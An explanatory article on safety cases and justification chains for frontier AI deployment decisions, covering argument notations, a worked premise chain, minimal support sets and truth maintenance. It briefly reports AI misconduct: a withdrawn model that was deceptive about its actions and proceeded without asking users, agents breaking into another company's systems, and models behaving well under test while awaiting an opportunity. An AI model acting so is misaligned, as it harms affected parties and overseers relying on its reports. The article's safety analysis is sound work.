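# Justification chains for AI deployment decisions: how necessary premises and their absence are represented

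## Safety cases and the decision to deploy an AI system

A deployment decision is a decision to make an AI system available to particular users on particular terms. It depends on a deployment claim, usually that the system is safe enough for that use over some period. That claim depends on other statements about what the system can do, how well its developer tested it and what people will do with it. Engineers in other industries present this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Here, a justification chain means all the steps from evidence and assumptions to the deployment claim, with every premise (every statement that a step relies on) written down.

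### Who decides, and what they permit

The developer normally decides whether to deploy a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), in fields where safety cases are established, the developer usually writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI companies choose their own thresholds. Some stop a release when a system crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards.

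Developers may also make more than one deployment decision for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, in which models run in sealed-off computing environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work, and external deployment, in which outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Outsiders know much less about internal deployment than about public release, although the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack governance mechanisms for these internal decisions.

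External deployment can involve very different permissions. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but then has no practical way to take them back. Or it can keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. A refusal to deploy can also be limited to one release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the reasons the company gave the *Wall Street Journal*: the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user. OpenAI kept the underlying model in use and still hoped to train later models from it.

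### Why a test score does not settle the matter

Suppose that a developer tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and the model fails every task. It is tempting to conclude that the model is safe to release in this respect. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list what else has to be true before that follows:

- A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, has identified the strategies that users or the AI system itself could pursue to cause the harm.
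- A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out those strategies.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks, reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, the period for which the decision holds, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
- The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and AI systems it stands in for.

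Clymer and colleagues think the last of these could be hard to justify, because users can combine a model with other software in ways that no red team has tried. The test score supports a sixth statement, that this model failed these tasks, but does not bear directly on the other five. The deployment claim depends on all six.

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, supplied a vocabulary for this sort of gap in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Take someone who claims that last night's soup is safe to eat. When a friend asks why, she answers that it went into the fridge at eight o'clock. Toulmin called this kind of evidence data. The friend then asks what the fridge has to do with it, and she answers that cooked soup keeps for three days in a fridge. This second answer is a warrant, a general rule that gives her a reason to count the data in favour of the claim. Toulmin's model has three further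 parts: backing for the warrant, such as official food-safety advice; a qualifier, such as "almost certainly"; and a rebuttal, a condition under which the conclusion would fail, such as the power going off overnight.

An argument is a claim together with everything offered in support of it, and a step is one inference within the argument, from some premises to one conclusion. If someone argues that soup is still safe to eat, her premises include the time it went into the fridge, the rule that soup keeps for three days, and the unstated premise that the fridge was cold all night. Strictly, evidence is the thing itself, such as a thermometer reading or a test log, and a premise is a statement someone makes based on it. A developer who reports only that a model failed its tests leaves readers to supply the warrant that connects this data to a conclusion.

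### The safety case and where it came from

Most later definitions of a safety case draw on the UK Ministry of Defence's, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader is to assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise. A folder of test reports or a checklist of good practice that the developer followed is not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why its contents show that the system is safe enough.

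Their sketch of a safety case for an imaginary frontier model shows how specific the parts can be. Under the objective, an event that kills at least 1,000 people is an unacceptable risk if its probability is 10<sup>-7</sup> or more per year. The scope includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software used with the model. Once the model exceeds that buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

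Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal introduction of the safety case to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had meant compliance with detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking comprehensively about whether its system was safe. With a safety case, the regulator instead sets the goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and railway operators came under similar rules in 1994. The Ministry of Defence requires them in its safety management standard, and air traffic service providers write them for their systems. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective,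 but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that such evidence is hard to produce when the relevant accidents are rare.

### Two notations

Long arguments are hard to check in prose, so safety engineers often draw them as diagrams. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, partly because they had found Toulmin's layout awkward for safety arguments. A GSN diagram has a goal at the top, which is the claim the writer wants to establish. Strategies describe how a goal breaks into smaller goals, and solutions at the bottom point to test results, analyses and other evidence. Context, assumption and justification boxes attach to the side of a goal or strategy. A small diamond beneath a goal or strategy means that the writer has not yet developed it.

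Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard developed, has fewer parts. A claim rests on an argument, which rests on smaller claims or evidence. A side-claim can state why the argument is good.

| Role | Toulmin | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to establish | Claim | Goal | Claim |
| What it finally rests on | Data | Solution | Evidence |
| Why the step holds | Warrant | Strategy, with a justification | Argument, with a side-claim |
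| Conditions | Rebuttal, qualifier | Context, assumption | Wording of the claims and side-claims |

The third row is a loose match because a GSN strategy often describes only how the writer divided the goal ("argue over each hazard in turn"). The reason for thinking the division covers everything goes into a justification, which the writer may leave out.

A diagram can also make a weak argument look stronger than it is. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. The Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing fourteen people, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, warned that a diagram whose top goal is "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can lead its writers to a conclusion they have already assumed. He also complained of yards-long charts that had become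 an end in themselves.

### Frontier AI takes up the idea

Two 2024 papers did the most to bring safety cases into frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues proposed a six-step method that begins with a description of the system and its proposed deployment and ends with the risks that arise when many copies of a model interact. They sorted safety arguments into four families: the system cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), control measures prevent it from doing so (control), it would not do so even though it could (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). Buhl and colleagues argued that companies and regulators should use safety cases in governance. The UK's AI Security Institute took up safety cases as a research agenda in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

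By 2026 safety cases were a common idea but were used in limited ways. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies used them for partial or specific risks, that there was little guidance on how to incorporate the results of a risk analysis, and that there was no agreement that the method suits a technology that changes this fast. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood hazards, and a case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. The link between a safety case and a deployment decision is also sometimes unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its 2025 case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that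 safety cases risk becoming detached from the understanding that responsible decisions need. On that view, a decision-maker has to understand the system in its context and why its safety is sufficient, and a finished document does not guarantee either.

### Form without upkeep

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work at York, where GSN began, make the most direct criticism of the 2024 work from within safety engineering. They argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the name and layout of the safety case but not the practice of maintaining it from the start of development until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. The safety cases that AI researchers have sketched mostly start from a finished model and argue that tests have found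 nothing dangerous in it.

They add that Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both recommend safety cases because safety-critical industries use them. This reason fails if AI safety cases don't use the techniques those industries rely on.

Some of the complaints concern the arguments themselves. Feakins and colleagues examined *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a CAE template for cyber risk. They found a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack linked directly to evidence, with no argument connecting the two, so in Toulmin's terms the warrant is missing.

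Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors wrote before this criticism appeared, but their papers give reasons for starting with deployment. Companies and regulators would soon have to decide whether to release particular systems, and the demands on them were vague. Clymer and colleagues mention a California bill that called for a "positive safety determination" from developers without specifying what evidence would support one. Developers already had safety policies based on capability thresholds and tests, and Buhl and colleagues saw that these policies contained an implicit argument for deployment that only needed to be made explicit. Neither group treated deployment as the only concern. Clymer and colleagues say that their method could be adapted to decisions about training, that extending the deployment window should prompt a reassessment, and that auditors should keep checking a case and revoke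 certification if new evidence invalidates it.

Part of the disagreement is about emphasis, and how much the rest matters seems to depend on the kind of argument. If a model really could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, how the developer built it matters little, and a case that begins at deployment may be adequate. It is much less plausible that such a case would be adequate for a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the model could cause the harm but will not. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence on its own, since the model may be waiting for a better opportunity, so a reviewer would want to know what the training rewarded. But the York remedy has its own difficulty, because frontier AI lacks the established standards from which engineers in other fields derive safety requirements, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and AI developers can seldom show which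 training decision prevents which failure.

Practice has since moved some way toward the critics, apparently more because of accidents than arguments. OpenAI tightened its requirements after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to the Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also call for a plan to pause all related training when a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, which is a kind of upkeep. thezvi welcomed the requirements but doubted that meeting them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently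 advanced system. The documentation requirement also applies to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover pre-training choices too, such as changes that would limit what a model learns about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

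## Writing a deployment claim as a chain of premises

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, M, is safe to release because it failed a dangerous task in testing and has safeguards against misuse. A reader could believe both facts and still not know which users the claim covers, how long it is meant to hold, or whether the safeguards would be enough if the tests turned out to be faulty. Writing the announcement as a chain of premises forces the developer to answer these questions.

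### Stating the claim

A usable claim specifies the system, the use, the setting and the period. Here the claim, C, is that M is safe enough to offer through an API for six months. An API (application programming interface) lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so C does not cover publishing M's weights. The claim must also define "safe enough", which here means that customers cannot use M to cause severe harm. A real developer would also have to define "severe".

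Buhl and colleagues hold that the top claim of a safety case must be about outcomes. "The developer tested M with the best available methods" and "M's design follows a safety standard" could therefore be premises lower in the chain, but neither could replace C.

The developer also chooses how strong a claim to make. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) contrast a claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a claim that the probability of misuse causing more than a stated financial loss or number of deaths is below a stated percentage. The absolute claim is simpler to read, but the developer may have good grounds only for the probabilistic one. C is an absolute claim, which keeps the example's logic simple but makes C's premises harder to establish.

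The same model may need a different claim when another company deploys it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses the example of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code. RobotCorp's claim has to cover the people near the robots, whom a claim about API customers would leave out. According to the paper, such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could include in their own safety cases, but frontier developers do not currently supply one.

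### From the claim to its premises

To break C down, the developer asks what would make it true. If the dangerous task is the only route to severe harm, M would meet the standard if it could not do the task at all, or if it could but safeguards stopped customers from using it that way. The developer then asks why anyone should believe that M cannot do the task, and the answer starts with the tests M failed. Repeating the question gives eight statements.

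| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| C | M is safe enough to offer through an API for six months |
| I | M cannot do the dangerous task |
| G | The dangerous task is blocked |
| P1 | M failed the dangerous task in tests |
| P2 | The tests drew out M's full ability |
| P3 | The tested version is the deployed one |
| P4 | Safeguards block the task in use |
| P5 | This task is the only route to severe harm |

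Four rules connect them. The arrow means that if everything on its left is true, the statement on its right is true as well.

- P1, P2 and P3 → I
- P4 → G
- I and P5 → C
- G and P5 → C

The rule P4 → G adds almost nothing, because G is little more than P4 restated as a result. Its purpose is to give the safeguards argument an intermediate conclusion. The developer can then replace P4 with several premises that support G, without changing the rest of the chain. For example, the new premises might be that a filter catches the dangerous requests and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying.

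Each statement must be worded carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored, so they replace it with the claim that the system handled N successive demands without failure and had no other failures. P1 has the opposite problem, because fifty recorded failures are weak evidence if M succeeded twice in an unofficial trial. It has to mean that M failed every time anyone at the company tried the task. P3 has to hold for all six months, because the developer might update M in the second month. P2 has to cover M's ability when customers connect it to other software. The short forms in the table stand for these fuller statements.

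Writers do not have to invent each kind of step for themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a set of five standard ones for CAE arguments, each with conditions that the writer must meet. Barrett and colleagues use three of these in a hypothetical case about cyberattacks:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. To show that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days, they divide the work into monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown.
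- Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

The step from P1 to I is a substitution, because the developer wants to know what M can do but measures what M did in the tests.

### Where the chain stops

The developer could ask "why believe that?" forever, but in practice each branch ends either at evidence or at an assumption that the developer declares. P1 ends at the test logs. P3 could end at a record showing that the file the testers used is identical to the one on the servers. For P4, the evidence might be reports from people the developer paid to get past the safeguards. P2 is harder to support because testers can report only what they thought to try.

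Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, proposes that every step should rest either on evidence or on other claims, never on a mixture. He calls a step from evidence to a claim evidential and a step from claims to a further claim a reasoning step. If a test log and a claim directly support the same conclusion, the writer should add a new claim that describes what the log establishes. In M's chain, that claim is P1. Without it, the developer would have to infer what M cannot do from the log and two claims together. P1 also lets a reviewer ask separately whether the log shows that M failed and whether M's failure means what the developer thinks it means.

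P5 rests on a declared assumption because nobody can collect evidence for every way a model might contribute to severe harm, although a red team can find more of them. GSN diagrams draw assumptions to one side, so a reader may mistake them for background. But Rushby finds little logical difference between an assumption and any other sub-claim, since the conclusion depends on the truth of both. P5 therefore appears in the rules in the same way as P1.

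Read literally, P5 is also almost certainly false, because a capable model can contribute to harm in more than one way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods", a term that covers the simplifications and models an argument uses because they are true enough for the decision at hand. The paper proposes that developers search for them and show that each is true enough. For P5, they would have to argue that every other way of contributing to harm is either much less likely or much less harmful. It seems better to state P5 without qualification and defend it as an approximation than to soften it with "main" or "principal", because the rules for C would not work with the softened version.

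### Joint and alternative support

P1, P2 and P3 support I jointly, rather than as independent reasons that each add some weight. I does not follow if M failed the tests but the testers had used poor prompts, or if the tests were excellent but the developer then released a different version. A developer that doubles the number of tests strengthens P1 but not P3.

I and G, by contrast, are alternatives. Given P5, either is enough to derive C. If a customer shows in the third month that M can do the task after all, the developer loses I but can still derive C from G, as long as the safeguards hold. The developer's original announcement mentioned both tests and safeguards but didn't make clear whether C needed both or only one. A simple diagram with lines from C to I, G and P5 would be ambiguous in the same way. Writing two separate rules for C removes the ambiguity.

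The accurate term for this structure is a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. "Chain" is a loose word for it, because a chain has one link after another, while C has two routes leading to it and P5 belongs to both. It isn't a tree either, because each statement in a tree supports only one step. Rushby points out that an item of evidence or a sub-claim in a safety argument may support several. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a formula containing the fraction *x*/*y*, which is meaningless unless *y* is nonzero. A writer establishes that *y* is nonzero once and then relies on it wherever the fraction appears.

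The arrows must not form a loop. Suppose a reviewer asks for support for P2, and the developer replies that the tests can't have missed any ability because M plainly lacks it. P2 would then rest on I, which already rests on P2. Barrett and colleagues list this circularity among the mistakes that a tidy notation does not prevent. Another is equivocation, in which a word changes meaning between steps. For example, "the task" might mean a laboratory exercise in P1 and a real attack in P5.

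### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. In an inductive step, the premises make the conclusion probable or credible but do not guarantee it. "M failed the task two hundred times, so M cannot do it" is inductive. Adding P2 and P3 makes the step deductive, as long as P2 means that M would have succeeded in the tests if it could do the task.

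Barrett and colleagues judge whole arguments by a standard called Natural Language Deductivism, which falls between everyday argument and formal proof. It sets two conditions:

1. Every deductive step must be logically valid, meaning that the form of the argument alone guarantees the conclusion if the premises are true.
2. Every inductive step must pass a threshold of probability or credibility that someone has fixed in advance.

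Their seven-day example shows how a step can be made to meet the validity condition. Good monitoring, a prompt revision of the safety case and a working shutdown procedure do not guarantee that the model will be offline within seven days, since time could pass between one activity and the next. So they add a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. The inference then needs only two of the simplest rules in logic. Conjunction introduction joins several true statements with "and", and modus ponens lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". For M, the developer joins P1, P2 and P3 into one statement and applies the rule that leads from them to I.

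The threshold condition applies mostly at the bottom of the chain, where evidence meets a claim, and it depends on some way of weighing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence has weight only if it would look different were the claim false. One measure they recommend takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two:

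(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here *e* is the evidence, *c* is the claim, ¬*c* means the claim is false, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose M's testers tried several better prompts and M's score did not improve. This result is very likely, say 0.9, if P2 is true and the tests had already drawn out M's full ability. It is also fairly likely, say 0.6, if M has an ability that none of those prompts reached. The measure is then 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. If the testers had instead fine-tuned M on examples of the task and it still failed, the second probability might be 0.1, and the measure would rise to 0.8. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer to rate such probabilities as low, medium or high.

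AI developers also have to set the threshold themselves, because there is no industry standard. Natural Language Deductivism makes them state it but cannot show that it is high enough.

### The objection that real arguments are rarely deductive

Most arguments that people find convincing in science, law or engineering do not guarantee their conclusions. Critics of deductivism complain that it leaves no room for degrees of support and misdescribes how people argue. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a related point about AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Engineers of aircraft or reactors work from precise specifications, and their safety arguments typically break down deductively. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. They often infer safety by arguing that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which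 may never have been formally certified. A firm may also update its model without notifying the companies that build on it, so even P3 may be out of those companies' control. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI assurance needs statistical, empirical and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation) alongside deduction.

Deductivists respond by moving the doubt into a premise. "M failed two hundred times, so it cannot do the task" leaves a reader uneasy without showing where the problem is. Once the developer writes P2 down, a critic can dispute it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that deductive steps leave doubts "nowhere to hide". Rushby wants all of an argument's uncertainty to be in its evidential steps, and the reasoning above them to work like a proof. He argues that reviewers have no clear criterion for judging an inductive reasoning step, so writers add supporting material just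 in case, which makes the argument longer for an uncertain benefit. For a similar reason, he regrets Toulmin's influence on safety cases. Logic lets a reviewer check the reasoning without settling the facts, and Rushby thinks Toulmin gave up this separation because he was concerned with disputes, such as those in ethics, where people may not agree on the premises.

This reply answers part of the objection. Comparative arguments, for example, are easy to write in deductive form: M is no riskier than the system it replaces, that system is acceptably safe, so M is acceptably safe. This form makes explicit that the argument depends on the safety of the older system, which is the weakness Lee and colleagues identify. Their statistical and empirical reasoning still has a place, mainly in the evidential steps.

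But a writer can make any step valid by adding the side-claim "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Another part of Barrett and colleagues' example starts from the claim that no new type of attack has ever cost more than a billion dollars in the week after its detection, and concludes that a new attack carried out with AI would not either. The step is valid only because of a side-claim that the past is a good guide here, and a reader who doubted the forecast will now doubt the side-claim. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an inference can be valid without being plausible. Deductive form doesn't change the amount of doubt, but it helps reviewers find the doubt and argue about it.

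Rushby called his proposal "radical" and left open whether it would be feasible. Five years later he and Bloomfield were more flexible. They accept inductive steps early in a project, and later where a deductive step seems impossible, provided the writer acknowledges the gap. They suggest that software could fill the gap with a dummy side-claim reading "something missing here", which makes the step formally deductive but remains visibly unsupported until someone deals with it. For a chain as short as M's, deductive rules add only a few sentences and seem worth having, though they do not make P2 or P5 easier to establish.

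### Keeping the reasons attached

The rules for M record which statements lead to which, but not why anyone accepts the statements. Justification logic, a branch of mathematical logic, adds the reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), it grew out of attempts to describe mathematical proofs, and Sergei Artemov wrote the axioms for the original system in 1995. Its basic formula, *t*:F, means that *t* is a reason for F, whereas ordinary logics of knowledge can express only that someone knows or believes F.

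The main operation combines reasons. If *s* is a reason for "F implies G" and *t* is a reason for F, then *s*·*t* is a reason for G. In symbols, *s*:(F → G) and *t*:F give (*s*·*t*):G.

Let *p*1, *p*2 and *p*3 be the developer's reasons for P1, P2 and P3, such as a test log, a report on how hard the testers tried and a record of file versions. Let *r* be its reason for the rule that leads to I, written as "P1 implies that P2 implies that P3 implies I". The developer applies the operation three times:

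- *r*·*p*1 is a reason for "P2 implies that P3 implies I".
- (*r*·*p*1)·*p*2 is a reason for "P3 implies I".
- ((*r*·*p*1)·*p*2)·*p*3 is a reason for I.

The last expression contains every item the developer used to reach I, including its reason for the rule. Two more applications, which bring in the rule from I and P5 to C and a reason *p*5 for P5, give a reason for C. If the report *p*2 later proves worthless, anyone can find the conclusions that relied on it by checking which reasons contain *p*2. The developer's other reason for C, which goes through the safeguards, does not contain *p*2, so it is unaffected.

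Many justification logics have a second operation for alternatives. If *s* is a reason for F, then *s* + *t* is also a reason for F, for any *t*. The encyclopedia compares *s* and *t* to two volumes of a reference work, where the pair contains sufficient grounds for a statement if one volume does. The developer can therefore add the tests-based reason for C to the safeguards-based one, and the sum is a reason for C as long as either of them is.

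Justification logic does not assess whether a reason is a good one. Artemov (2018), in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, gives the example of 16/64 = 1/4. The equation is true, and the right reason is that dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. Crossing out the two sixes gives the same answer but is not a valid reason. He therefore separates the reasons a person accepts from the reasons that produce knowledge. Similarly, M might be safe because its safeguards work, while the developer's confidence comes entirely from badly run tests. C would be true, but the developer would have accepted it for a bad reason, which could fail when applied to the next model. Other versions of the logic grade reasons by strength. Kokkinis (2018), in *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic*, describes one that can express that a piece of evidence justifies a statement with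 a probability of at least 30%.

In the most basic version, one can prove only conditional results about which statements have reasons, such as that if *x* is a reason for A and *y* is a reason for B, then some combination of them is a reason for F. Similarly, M's developer can show only that C follows if its reasons for P1, P2, P3 and P5 are good, or if its reasons for P4 and P5 are good.

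## When a premise is necessary

M's developer can argue for C from the tests or from the safeguards, but both arguments depend on P5, the statement that the dangerous task is the only route to severe harm. P5 is therefore necessary to the developer's case, and a reviewer with time to check only one premise should check P5. People also use "necessary" in two other senses, and what a reviewer can conclude from a failed premise depends on which sense they mean.

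### Three senses of "necessary"

Some statements must be true for C to be true. For example, C is false if M can do the dangerous task and nothing stops customers from using it for that task. C therefore requires that M cannot do the task or that something stops customers from using M for it. Neither half of this statement is necessary alone, and no premise in M's chain is worded like the combined statement.

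P5 is necessary for the argument but not for the truth of C. Suppose the red team missed a second route to severe harm, but M happens to be useless for it. Then P5 is false and the developer no longer has an argument for C, although C may still be true.

A rule can also require something whether or not the argument depends on it. Suppose the developer's policy requires an outside team to repeat the tests before any release, and the team cancels. Releasing M would break the policy, even though M is no more dangerous than before and every step from the premises to C still holds.

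Each of the three failures needs a different response. If M can do the task and nothing blocks it, the developer has to keep M off the API until better safeguards are in place. If P5 is false, the developer has to find out whether M could help with the newly discovered route. If the outside team cancels, the developer can find another team or ask whoever owns the policy for an exemption.

Aviation has many requirements of the third kind. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and only 26 for Level D, whose failure would have minor effects (Rushby 2017, slides). At Level D, developers don't have to show that the software's algorithms are accurate. An inaccurate algorithm makes software equally incorrect at both levels, but the guidelines require less at Level D because failure would do less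 harm. Rushby concludes that the arguments behind the lower levels are deliberately flawed.

### Minimal support sets

In the second sense, a premise is necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal support set. A support set is a consistent set of premises from which the claim can be derived, and it is minimal if removing any premise would make the claim impossible to derive from the rest. The set must be consistent because anything follows from a contradiction.

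To compute the sets for C, start at the bottom of the chain and work up:

- I has one minimal support set, {P1, P2, P3}.
- G has one, {P4}.
- C has {P1, P2, P3, P5}, through I.
- C also has {P4, P5}, through G.

All five premises together also support C, but that set is not minimal because the developer could drop P4 and still support C. P5 is the only necessary premise because it is the only one in both of C's minimal sets.

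A quicker way to test a single premise is to delete it and check whether C still follows from the rest. If C follows without P4, some minimal support set lacks P4, so P4 is not necessary. If C does not follow without P5, every support set must contain P5, so P5 is necessary. The test is reliable only if adding premises can never invalidate a derivation. This is true of M's rules but would not be true of a rule containing "unless".

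New evidence can change which premises are necessary. If customers find a way past the safeguards, P4 fails and only {P1, P2, P3, P5} remains, so P1, P2 and P3 become necessary as well. A reviewer who accepted a thin report for P2 because the safeguards were a backup would then have to re-examine that report.

A sufficient set of premises is minimal if removing any one of them makes it insufficient. Every smallest sufficient set is minimal, but a minimal set may be larger than another sufficient set. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) makes this distinction in studying how much of a language model's written reasoning its answer requires. C has two minimal sets, one with four premises and one with two. A reviewer who looked only at the smaller one would wrongly conclude that P4 is necessary.

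Engineers face a similar problem when they prove properties of system designs. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016) describes a way to extract from a proof a near-minimal set of the design elements it uses, and raises the question of how many such sets one property has. If a property has several proofs, there may be several equally valid traceability matrices, the tables that link requirements to the parts of a design that satisfy them, although engineers often talk about "the" traceability matrix. Similarly, a developer who shows reviewers one complete route to C has not shown them which premises in that route C could do without.

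### How truth maintenance keeps track

The technique of attaching minimal sets to each conclusion comes from artificial intelligence research of the 1980s. A truth maintenance system is a program that records what another program has inferred, and from what. Early versions kept a single set of current beliefs and had trouble switching to a different one. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposed a system that could work with many sets of assumptions at once. De Kleer had been working on software that diagnosed faulty circuits. The software assumed that each component worked, and a measurement that contradicted its predictions showed that at least one of a particular group of assumptions was false.

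His system gives every statement a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that support it. A label must meet four conditions. It is sound if the statement follows from every set listed, and consistent if none of those sets leads to a contradiction. It is complete if every consistent set that supports the statement contains one of the listed sets, and minimal if no listed set contains another. With P1 to P5 as the assumptions, the label of C is its list of minimal support sets.

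When someone adds an inference, the system updates the labels as follows:

1. It takes one set from the label of each statement on the left of the inference and merges them. It does this for every possible combination, and includes the sets that come from other inferences to the same conclusion.
2. It deletes any set that contains another, and any set that contains a combination already known to be contradictory.
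3. If the conclusion's label has changed, it repeats the process for everything that depends on that conclusion.

De Kleer gives an example with five assumptions, A to E. The statement *x* + *y* = 1 has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and *x* = 1 has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is contradictory. The program infers *y* = 0 from the two statements. Merging each set in one label with each set in the other gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The program deletes {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains {A, B, E}. Both remaining sets include B and C, so those assumptions are necessary for *y* = 0, while A, D and E are not.

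A user records that P4 has failed by marking {P4} as contradictory, and the system deletes it from every label. If P5 fails too, C's label becomes empty. An empty label means that C does not follow from any consistent set of assumptions, not that C is false. Circular reasoning also leaves labels empty, because statements that rest only on each other never acquire a supporting set.

The method can require a lot of computation. Five premises have 32 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, and Reiter and de Kleer (1987) note that finding all the minimal supports is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. However, de Kleer found it hard to construct a problem that forced his system to consider every subset. A reviewer who wants to know only whether P5 is necessary can use the deletion test instead, which takes one pass through the rules.

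### The objection that necessity depends on the rules

P5 is necessary only because of the rules the developer wrote. Suppose the developer adds two premises, P6 (M is no riskier than a model already on sale) and P7 (that model is safe enough), and a rule that P6 and P7 together lead to C. C now has a third minimal support set, {P6, P7}, which shares no premises with the others. No premise is necessary any more, although M has not changed. A developer could add premises and rules in this way to make an embarrassing premise look optional.

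The objection is right about the definition. Reiter and de Kleer stress that a minimal support is relative to what the system has been told, which may leave out relevant information. This seems to be the right kind of necessity for a review, because the developer is asking other people to rely on a written case, and the reviewer has found that this case provides no way to reach C without P5. If the developer has another reason to believe C, it can write it down for the reviewer to examine.

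Reviewers can also dispute an added rule. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any inference that someone may later want to withdraw. Let R1 and R3 be the assumptions that the two rules leading to C through the tests are correct, R2 and R4 the same assumptions for the two rules through the safeguards, and R5 the one for the new rule. The minimal support sets become {R1, R3, P1, P2, P3, P5}, {R2, R4, P4, P5} and {R5, P6, P7}. If reviewers reject R5 or P6, the third set disappears and P5 is necessary again. They should therefore compute necessity twice, once for the case as submitted and once using only the rules and premises they accept.

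### Hidden premises

Computing support sets works only if the premises are on the page. Logicians call an argument that leaves one out an enthymeme. Suppose the developer had written only "M failed the dangerous task in tests, so it cannot do the task." A reviewer can look for what is missing in three steps:

1. Ask for the warrant. Why does failing these tests show that M cannot do the task? The writer can save the reader the trouble by recording the answer in advance. In the safety case for RobotCorp's coding agent, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warrants state what the steps depend on.
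2. Look for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. M might have failed every test because the testers wrote poor prompts.
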